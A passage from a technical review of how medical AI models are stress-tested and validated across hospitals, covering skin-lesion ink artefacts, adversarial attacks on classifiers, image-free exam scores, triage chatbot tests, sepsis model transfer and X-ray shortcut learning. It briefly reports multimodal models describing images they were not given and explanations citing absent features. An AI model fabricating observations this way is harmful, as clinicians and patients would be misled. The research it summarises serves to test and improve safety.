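The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. The AUROC fell by less than 0.05, probably because the ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as benign moles and so left much of the ranking intact. The experiment can't show whether ink affects sensitivity, because it included only 23 melanomas and the difference came from just one of them.

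Winkler and colleagues intervened in the causal sense by marking every mole regardless of its appearance, which removed the usual causal arrow from appearance to ink. Two photographs of the same mole may still differ slightly in angle or lighting, but heat maps of the pixels that influenced the scores also highlighted the ink. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the network came to treat ink as a warning sign because marks were more common on the melanomas in its training data, which would make ink a shortcut. Their experiment did not test this explanation, since it examined only the trained network.

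Cropping worked very well as a repair, and it requires no causal model, only the causal judgement that ink is not part of the disease. But the cropped images gave 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by removing other distractions in the surrounding skin. The difference in false alarms between marked and unmarked images is therefore the fair measure of the harm from ink.

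The harm ink does in a clinic depends on how many photographs contain it. Specificity would fall from 84% to about 82% if one in 20 benign moles were marked, and to about 65% if half were. Winkler and colleagues recommend not marking the skin before photographing it for a network, which takes a clinic almost no effort.

### Attacks and the motive for them

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, were concerned with people who deliberately alter an input to get the answer they want. They had fooled three accurate medical image classifiers with changes too small to see. In their example, a network classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence, then as malignant with 100% confidence after the attack. They stressed that their success doesn't mean the network is unreliable in ordinary use.

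Finlayson and colleagues therefore based their case for concern on motive, using American medical billing as their example. Insurers use software to decide which claims to pay, and some doctors already shape their records to suit it. Some of this is fraud, such as billing for a more expensive service than the patient received, but other cases are harder to classify. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to use the billing code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended instead that they list the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, which would still be truthful. Finlayson and colleagues argued that if insurers began to require a melanoma classifier's result before paying for the removal of a mole, people would have the same reasons to manipulate photographs.

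Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that many such manipulations resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the proposed defences might do more harm than good. One of Finlayson and colleagues' own hypothetical examples supports him. In it, a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller types particular phrases into the record because an algorithm would otherwise refuse the prescription.

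In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, and there still appears to be no well-documented case. In 2026 Swedish researchers described how people could corrupt the data from AI note-taking software by arranging many medical visits with scripted histories, but they told Karolinska Institutet (2026) that this was "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident". The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a good one would be hard to notice and an insurer that discovered one might not publicise it. Even so, deep CAMA's resistance to attacks on handwritten digits addresses a danger that remains largely theoretical in medicine.

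Finlayson and colleagues thought that keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they were resilient might do more harm than good, given how many patients the algorithms could help. They suggested smaller steps instead, such as storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera or scanner captures it, so that investigators could later detect tampering.

### Exam questions without the pictures

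More recent stress tests use general-purpose models that accept text and images and reply in words. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, and *Nature Medicine* published the research in June 2026. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), which pair a short case with one or more images. The table gives two models' 2025 scores. Guessing would score about 20% on the 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image.

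| Change | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 743 from NEJM | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Image removed | 1,141 from JAMA | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Image removed | 175 that need the image | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Options reordered, image shown | The same 175 | 66.3% → 70.9% | 67.4% → 70.3% |
| Options reordered, no image | The same 175 | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
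| All wrong options replaced, image shown | The same 175 | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
| All wrong options replaced, no image | The same 175 | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% |
| Image swapped so that another option is correct | 40 from NEJM | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

Removing the image takes away the evidence for the correct answer, so it does not test robustness in the usual sense. A careful doctor would decline to answer. GPT-4o, an older model, often declined and scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions, and Gu and colleagues think declining may be the better behaviour. The scores without images are more useful as a test of the exam. GPT-5 answered 38% of these questions correctly without the image, so it must be using other clues, such as how common each disease is or a memory of the published answer. The same clues probably also raise its score with the image. The small drop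 on the JAMA questions suggests that many of them hardly require the image.

Marcus's *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* describes a more extreme case from researchers at Stanford. Their model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without access to any X-rays. The researchers also found that leading models readily described images they had not been given.

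Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5 then did no better than guessing. Exam writers usually choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the original options were presumably one of the clues that helped the model narrow down the disease. With the image, the same swap raised the score to 91%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

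Reordering the options comes closest to a pure stress test, since it changes nothing medical. Gu and colleagues write in their abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes", but these scores give that claim little support. With the image shown, GPT-5 answered 8 more of the 175 questions correctly after the reordering, and none of the five models' accuracy changed by more than 5 percentage points. Accuracy fell mainly when the image was missing and the models were already partly guessing. Some answers may still have flipped in both directions and cancelled out in the scores.

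The results with swapped images are more worrying for a hospital. Here the correct answer changed, so a model reading the image should have changed its answer too. GPT-5 lost 32 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 33, as expected if they had linked some questions to remembered answers. Gu and colleagues concede that the new images may have been harder to interpret, and 40 questions is a small sample.

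The researchers also changed the instructions, asking the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and a radiology collection. This lowered accuracy for every model except the smaller o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. When the researchers read the explanations, they found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image.

### Misspelled and missing words

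Patients rarely write the way exam questions are written. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to text, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, and deleted words. They tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT (an older model trained on medical text) on three tasks: judging the sentiment of a message, identifying the type of disease in a research abstract, and answering questions about a medical note.

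The models were more robust than the researchers had expected. In 270 comparisons with the original text, performance improved in 38, fell by less than 5% in 113, fell by 5 to 50% in 104 and fell by more than half in 15. Twelve of those 15 came from the GPT model, all in the sentiment and abstract tasks. Deleting words did the most damage, which is unsurprising because it can remove necessary information, whereas a misspelled "diabetes" is still recognisable.

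Some of the improvements reflect the choice of labels more than the model's ability. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease". The model classified it as a neoplasm, which is also correct but counted as an error. When the researchers garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the official label.

The heaviest setting introduced typing errors in 50% of all characters, far more than most patients would make. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research that found at least one typing error in about 14% of health searches. The results for light damage are therefore the most relevant to ordinary use, and the models usually did well in those tests.

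Later in 2026 another team included misspellings and everyday wording in MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions that test the safety of medical language models. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), all 16 models the team tested did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on the safety questions. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average outscored the four models chosen for comparison. Instructing the models to behave safely helped only slightly and inconsistently.

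The models did worst when only the patient's race changed. The researchers asked them to predict death or health care costs for otherwise identical cases, and counted a model as fair if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

This test depends heavily on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. A patient's sex can affect the risk of dying, so a prediction that ignores it isn't necessarily better. Similarly, Blaas and colleagues found that leaving out a patient's characteristics can make a model less robust. The assumption is easier to defend for race when the medical facts are the same. Even then, a model whose estimates vary when the same question is repeated could fail the test without responding to race.

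### Triage advice

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that the public was already using. They ran the test in January 2026, the month OpenAI launched it. They used 30 medical scenarios, each with and without objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. They sent each version in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or sex, mentioned an obstacle to getting care, or added that family or friends had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

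The best-known result is that the chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 replies about only two scenarios. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. It never underestimated the urgency in 128 replies about four more obvious emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. Across all six scenarios, the rate was 17%.

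Those results measure accuracy, while the stress test itself is the comparison between variants, and its results were milder. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 replies when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 8 of 240 when they had not. But doctors had judged two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable in each of these cases, and only 3 of the 480 replies were less urgent than either. When a serious case had a single correct answer, playing down the symptoms made no significant difference. Neither did race, sex or obstacles to care, though the study was too small to exclude effects that would matter to patients.

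Adding medical data had a more alarming effect in one scenario, in which a patient reported suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 variants without laboratory values and vital signs, but in none of the variants that included them. In another scenario about suicidal thoughts, adding the data increased the number of variants with the message from 7 to 16.

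An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated a similar objection by changing the test's format, starting with an asthma case of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For GPT-5.2, the count rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

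The pattern differed when the researchers gave six models the 60 original cases from the ChatGPT Health study. Average accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompts. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, accuracy was 78.7% with free replies and 84.4% when the models had to choose a letter. For the two disputed emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of replies to the original prompts. With the rewritten messages, they did so in 50% of free replies and 21% of letter replies.

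All of those low free replies advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as "within 24–48 hours" because that was the closest option on the scale. Many free replies also told the patient to check something and seek emergency care depending on the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that this makes the 52% figure unreliable as a general estimate. But the advice could still be unsafe, because a patient with worsening asthma may not be able to wait for an appointment later in the day.

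Their rewriting also shows how hard it is to keep the correct answer fixed. They asked a language model to put the 60 cases into patients' words without adding or removing facts. A doctor who checked the results found that eight had changed in urgency or content, so the researchers replaced them. Without that check, they would have counted some justified changes in advice as failures. The correct answers were also open to dispute. When a doctor reviewed 15 difficult replies, the urgency level they thought appropriate fell within the official range in only 6.

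### Whether newer models have the same weaknesses

OpenAI's spokesperson also said that the company continuously updates the model behind ChatGPT Health. The same objection applies to most of this evidence. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and the newest models in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' tests date from early 2026. The companies have released stronger models since, so these scores can't show how current ones would do. Gu and colleagues found that newer generations did better even under their stress tests, but described the gains as modest.

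A newer model is not necessarily better at a particular task. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 triage cases in their basic form, and the models averaged 81.8%, while ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0%. Fixed question sets become less informative over time because their answers can end up in the training data. Pan and colleagues propose replacing them with "dynamic red-teaming", which means repeatedly trying to make a model fail. MCML (2026), a research centre in Munich, reports that this can reveal weaknesses that fixed medical tests may miss.

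## Retrospective studies across hospitals and years

Retrospective studies compare a model's performance across real hospitals or periods instead of altering its inputs. Researchers train a model on stored records from one hospital (the source), run it on records from another (the target), and check its predictions against what happened to the patients. Because the records already exist and nobody's treatment changes, one study can cover hundreds of thousands of patients.

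If the score falls at the target, the model may fit the new hospital badly, or the patients there may be harder to predict for any model. To separate these explanations, researchers can also train a model on the target's own records and test it on other patients there. Write A(S→T) for the AUROC of a model trained at source S and tested at target T. Then:

total drop = difficulty gap + transfer loss

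A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The difficulty gap is positive when the target hospital's own model performs worse on the target's data than the source hospital's model performs on the source's data. The transfer loss is how much performance the target hospital loses by using the source's model instead of training its own.

### Sepsis in three intensive care databases

In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) applied this design to 216,536 intensive care stays from three databases. MIMIC-IV holds records from one American hospital, eICU from many American hospitals, and HiRID from one Swiss hospital. The networks received up to 48 measurements for each hour, including vital signs and laboratory results, and had to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The researchers converted the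 units and applied one definition of sepsis to all three databases.

The measurements still differed between databases. The team calculated each variable's mean, variance, minimum and maximum for every stay. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of the 48 variables differed significantly on all four summaries. The two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, had the largest number of significant differences, probably because they are the largest and a statistical test can detect smaller differences in larger samples. But the sizes of the differences showed that these two were the most alike. Only 7 variables differed by a medium or large amount between them, compared with 16 for eICU and HiRID and 18 for MIMIC-IV and HiRID.

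Some of these differences may be easy to fix. Values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100 in one database and from 0 to 10 in the others. The researchers suspect that laboratories report the test differently. If so, a measurement shift remained even after they had carefully tried to put all the data on the same scale.

The table gives AUROCs for a convolutional network, with the gap and loss calculated from them.

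| Source → target | Source network at home | Source network at target | Target's own network | Difficulty gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.750 | −0.002 | 0.085 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.748 | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.748 | 0.002 | 0.072 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.748 | −0.046 | 0.059 |

Two other network designs gave similar results. In all 12 comparisons, the target's own network did better than the outside one, by 0.059 to 0.128.

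The last row shows why the local comparison matters. Sepsis was easier to predict in the Swiss records, where a locally trained network scored 0.748. The eICU network scored 0.689 there, only slightly below its 0.702 on eICU data, so a study without the local comparison would probably conclude that it had transferred well. When the Swiss network was tested on eICU data, about a third of its 0.138 drop arose because sepsis was harder to predict there.

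The eICU networks scored only about 0.70 even after training on 100,000 stays, but the cause could be the mixture of hospitals or less complete records rather than patients who are harder to predict. The target's own network isn't the best possible model, so the transfer loss may understate what a hospital could gain.

### What to do with local records

A hospital with labelled records of its own doesn't have to use an outside model unchanged. Tranchellini and colleagues compared five strategies:

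- **Direct use:** run the outside network as it is.
- **Fine-tuning or retraining:** continue training the outside network on local records. Fine-tuning adjusts only its last layers, while retraining adjusts every weight.
- **Target training:** train a new network on local records alone.
- **Supervised domain adaptation:** train on labelled records from both hospitals, with a penalty if the network's internal summaries of the two look statistically different. The study used two such penalties, called MMD and CORAL.
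- **Fusion:** train on both sets of records together, without a penalty.

The best strategy depended on how many local stays were available.

| Local stays for training | Best on average |
|---|---|
| None | Direct use is the only option |
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Supervised domain adaptation |
| 32,000 or more | Fusion by AUROC; target training by a measure that focuses on whether alarms are correct |

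For the convolutional network alone, retraining was also best with 32,000 stays or more.

Very small local samples were not enough to train a network from scratch. The convolutional network scored 0.567 when trained on about 1,200 Swiss stays, well below both outside networks. Training on about 2,400 stays raised its score to 0.679, roughly level with them.

Fine-tuning consistently did worse than the leading strategies, although it is the usual choice in published research. This may be because the last layers can only reweight features that earlier layers have extracted. If a laboratory value arrives on a different scale, the earlier layers extract distorted features, and adjusting the last layers can't fully correct them. Tranchellini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matches the reasoning behind methods that adapt a network from its early layers upwards.

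The advice for large hospitals is less secure. HiRID, the smallest database, had only 24,055 stays for training, too few to be the target in the largest group. Those tests used it only as a source for two larger databases. A hospital with 40,000 stays might benefit more from an outside database of 100,000. All the strategies except direct use also require the hospital to know which of its past patients had sepsis.

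### One hospital over twelve years

Models can also lose accuracy over time at the same hospital. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used MIMIC-IV records from 2008 to 2019. They trained networks on the first three years and tested them on later periods. Four hours after admission to intensive care, the networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the start of mechanical ventilation, and sepsis.

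The sepsis network deteriorated most, its AUROC falling by 0.090 by 2017–2019. Predictions of death and ventilation changed less, so a model's age alone doesn't determine how far it has declined. The study can't show how quickly the decline happened, because the anonymised records give dates only in three-year groups.

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers described 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. Doctors act when the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

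| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with adaptation | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

At a 10% threshold, one more missed case and seven more false alarms reduce the old model's net score by about 40%. Each false alarm cancels a ninth of a caught case at that threshold, so the score falls from 7 − 25/9 = 4.2 to 6 − 32/9 = 2.4.

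Guo and colleagues then tried five methods for making networks more robust. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that allow the same final classifier to work best in every period, which is similar to the idea of stable mechanisms in causal theory. Another method gives more weight to the period with the largest errors. The other three, including MMD and CORAL, make the network's internal summaries of different periods more alike, and could also use up to 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017–2019.

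None of the five methods was reliably better than ordinary training on the same years. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse, and applying the methods more strongly didn't help. Extending the data for ordinary training from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by up to 0.049.

MMD and CORAL failed here but were the best methods in the 2026 study for hospitals with 8,000 to 32,000 stays. The most obvious difference is that they used labelled records from the target hospital in the later study. Without labels, matching can hide a real change in prevalence, and Guo and colleagues cite other research in which such methods failed when the outcome rate changed. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this study concerned changes over time and the 2026 study concerned changes between hospitals.

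### Septic shock in Boston and Amsterdam

LiSep LSTM is a 2019 network that reads a patient's measurements in sequence and predicts septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) tested it on intensive care records from Boston (2001–2012) and Amsterdam (2003–2016) in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. The table shows the AUROCs.

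| Trained on | Tested in Boston | Tested in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.830 | 0.765 |
| Amsterdam | 0.595 | 0.885 |
| Both | 0.746 | 0.844 |

The transfer loss was 0.120 in Amsterdam and 0.235 in Boston. The network trained in Boston therefore transferred better, although the researchers write the opposite in their discussion. Amsterdam had only about a tenth as many patients with septic shock as Boston, so its network may have had too few examples. Training on data from both hospitals recovered part of the loss in each, but neither score reached that of the local network.

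The Boston network's predicted probabilities worsened more than its ranking. Their mean squared error in Amsterdam was 0.146, compared with 0.006 for the local network. The hospital would have had to recalibrate the Boston network before relying on its risk estimates.

Tan and colleagues had rescaled each hospital's measurements using that hospital's own mean and standard deviation. This removes any fixed offset between the hospitals' instruments, so such offsets can't explain the loss. It also removes any real difference in how ill the patients are on average, and removing that difference may itself do harm.

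Missing data are a more likely cause. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. The Amsterdam database also gives age and weight only in broad bands, to protect patients' privacy. A model running inside the hospital would receive the exact values, so anonymisation could account for part of the loss.

### X-ray networks that recognise the hospital

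Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

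A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Surprisingly, it also scored much lower when tested on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

AUROC measures how often a network ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without. In the combined data, over 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH. A network could therefore rank most pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking images solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

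A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers also varied the shortcut by assembling training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. Each set had the same number of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease, this is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary comparison of hospitals. However, the Indiana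 scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

The septic shock study has the same pattern. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.860 on their combined test data, higher than its score in either Boston or Amsterdam. In Boston, 8.8% of the hourly records were labelled as septic shock, compared with 0.55% in Amsterdam, so the network would raise its combined score by recognising the hospital, perhaps from which blood tests were missing. Tan and colleagues interpret the combined score as a sign of stable performance, but the separate scores are a safer guide.

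Training and using a model at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so a network could use the manufacturer as a shortcut for predicting it.

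### COVID-19 and the limits of outside testing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way to find out what the networks learned.

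The networks scored 0.992 on held-out images from the same collections and 0.76 on images from Spain. When networks were trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original collections, their scores fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where all the images came from one region.

A difference in labelling could have explained the drop. Some patients have a positive laboratory test but no visible sign of COVID-19 on their X-ray, and these patients were probably more common in the Spanish data. The researchers therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The drop remained after this change, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

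Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers as well as the lungs. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

External validation can miss a shortcut that works in both the source and target data. A network may recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back, at any hospital. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, it will raise the network's test score on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

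Methods that train a network to ignore the source of an image can't help when source and diagnosis match perfectly, because removing everything that reveals the source would also remove everything that reveals the disease. The practical remedy is to collect images of patients with and without the disease in the same places and process them in the same way.

DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", though complete information was not available. He said that doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and that hospitals, fearing liability, were unlikely to rely on a relatively untested system.

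The more recent *RoentMod* (2026) presents a model that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts in other models. Its data include 88,109 frontal X-rays from PadChest, the collection that supplied the uninfected Spanish patients in the COVID-19 study. As with Ibrahim and colleagues' generated X-rays, the results depend on the quality of the edits.

### Why the cause of a drop is hard to identify

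In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) trained pediatric appendicitis models on 430 patients from a children's hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested them on 301 patients from a general hospital in Düsseldorf. The models were not deep networks, but the study describes the differences between the two hospitals unusually well.

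The best overall model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), fell from an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.85 for diagnosis. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.85 for predicting surgery and from 0.90 to 0.75 for identifying complicated cases. At least five things had changed:

- **Age:** general surgeons treated children of 14 and over in Düsseldorf, so the study included only younger ones.
- **Referral:** family doctors and paediatricians in Düsseldorf tended to refer children whose appendicitis was already fairly clear. In Regensburg, the hospital often admitted uncertain cases for observation.
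- **Prevalence:** 76% of the Düsseldorf patients had appendicitis, compared with 57% in Regensburg.
- **Records:** the hospitals documented ultrasound findings differently, and Düsseldorf recorded nothing about blood flow in the appendix.
- **Period:** the Düsseldorf records included the COVID-19 pandemic, when families may have waited longer before seeking care.

How the researchers decided who had appendicitis may also have contributed. They relied on laboratory examination of the appendix for children who had an operation, and on a rule based on a clinical score and the width of the appendix on ultrasound for the others. The models received the same scores and width as inputs, so they could diagnose many of the children without operations correctly by learning the rule. About 62% of the Regensburg patients had no operation, compared with 20% in Düsseldorf. Part of the models' high score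 for diagnosis in Regensburg may therefore reflect how the researchers made the labels, though this wouldn't directly explain the drop for complicated cases.

The team then added 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training data and tested on the remaining 60 or so. The random forest's AUROC for diagnosis was 0.87, but with such a small test group this is not clearly different from 0.85. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that differences in missing data and reporting limited the gain. However, they did not train a model on Düsseldorf patients alone, so it is unclear how much of the lower performance came from moving the model to a new hospital and how much from diagnosis being harder there. Diagnosis may have been harder if doctors referred only children who already seemed to have appendicitis, because those who turned out not to have it would look more like those who did.

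A causal graph could list all these changes, but it wouldn't show how much each one contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to change one factor while holding the others fixed, as Zech and colleagues did with prevalence, or collect data in which the factors vary separately. For example, if the Düsseldorf hospital had used both documentation styles during the same months, researchers could compare them to separate the effect of documentation style from that of the pandemic.

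### From stored records to patient care

No model influenced treatment in these studies. In stored records, every value is available from its recorded time, but on a ward some results reach the computer late. Clinicians may also react to a prediction in ways that change the patient's later measurements. Tranchellini and colleagues did not estimate the net benefit of their networks because the databases contain no information about staff workload or the downsides of acting on an alarm.

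A fall in AUROC therefore doesn't directly measure harm. It may matter little if nurses would have noticed the same patients anyway. A model with a steady AUROC could also be useless if its correct alarms come after treatment has begun.

A model may also be unsafe for some patients at a hospital where it performs well on average. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that models used to compare intensive care units and to predict falls performed worse for patients who were unlike the training data. Software can flag such patients so that staff treat the predictions with caution. In Azizmalayeri's tests on tabular medical data, existing methods detected obvious differences but struggled with subtle ones.

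Measures that seem closer to patient care can mislead too. Tan and colleagues reported how long before septic shock each network gave its first warning. In Amsterdam the median was 46 hours for the Boston network and 47 for the local one, although their AUROCs differed by 0.120. The measure includes only patients whom the network correctly identified, and it starts from the first warning even if later predictions reversed it. A nurse who received one alarm two days early, followed by hours of reassuring predictions, might reasonably have ignored the alarm.

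## Comparisons of causality-based methods on hospital data

Invariant risk minimisation, one of the five methods that Guo and colleagues tried, is based on causal theory. It did no better than ordinary training at their hospital. Other researchers have tested causality-inspired methods on patient data from many more hospitals. A fair test compares each method with ordinary training on the same records, because a method can transfer well and still do no better than an ordinarily trained model.

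### Using only relationships that hold everywhere

Invariant prediction means using only relationships that hold in every training environment. It looks for a set of inputs, S, for which

E[Y | X_S = x] is the same in every environment

so patients with the same values of those inputs have the same average outcome at every hospital. The hope is that a relationship that holds at several different hospitals will also hold at the next one. The original algorithm tests every possible set of inputs, which soon becomes impossible. With 51 inputs there are more than two quadrillion sets.

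*Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models* (Knight, Jobe and Duan, 2025) avoids this search by giving each input a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a model uses the number of times a diagnosis appears in a patient's record, and in New York it underestimates the risk of patients with high counts. The method penalizes this pattern of error, which pushes the input's weight towards 0. Each environment keeps its own baseline risk, so the disease can be more common in one than in another.

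The method was tested on health records from All of Us, an American national research programme. The task was to predict kidney failure in patients whose kidneys already worked poorly, and the environments were US states. After training on Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New York, the invariant model had an AUROC of 0.837 in Illinois and 0.782 in Texas. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the pooled records had an AUROC of 0.779 in Illinois and 0.691 in Texas.

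These are large gains on real patients, but the training data contained only 43 cases of kidney failure, and the Texas test data only 16. The ordinary regression used all 51 inputs, while the invariant model used only five, including creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. With so few cases, a model with five inputs may do better simply because it is less prone to fitting noise. Knight and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing the invariant model with an ordinary method that also selects a few inputs.

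They then added records from California, after flipping each patient's outcome with a probability of one half. The invariant model's scores dropped to 0.531 in Illinois and 0.607 in Texas, and the ordinary regression's dropped to 0.603 and 0.513. A version that takes the median across states instead of the average scored 0.759 and 0.748. The corruption was artificial, but the results show that looking for invariant relationships can fail badly when one hospital's labels are unreliable.

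Invariance can also discard useful information. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer model with causes and symptoms as inputs. In a population with different skin tones, one group of symptoms relates differently to cancer, and a second group may or may not. A model that uses only the causes is safe whether or not the second group changes, but it ignores every symptom. If the developer knew that a symptom was stable, adding it would keep the model invariant and could make it much more accurate.

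Kostin and colleagues note that ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training environments usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant inputs, and that even the right inputs may predict poorly at the hospital in question.

A few local patients with known outcomes can help a hospital choose between candidate models. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that this requires the candidates' errors to differ by at least the order of log(*k*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of local patients. If the difference is ten times smaller, their procedure needs about ten times as many patients, while simple cross-validation may need a hundred times as many. When the difference is too small, no algorithm can reliably pick the better candidate, even with unlimited data from other hospitals.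 Large shifts produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful at hospitals very unlike the training ones.

### How anchor regression works

Anchor regression is a compromise between ordinary and invariant prediction. It keeps all the inputs but penalises a model whose predictions are systematically too high or too low in particular environments. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026; first released in 2025) applied it to 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. To their knowledge, this is the largest test of a causality-inspired method on a medical prediction problem.

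The method chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ [ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) × (1/nₑ) × (Σᵢ (yᵢ − Xᵢβ))² ]

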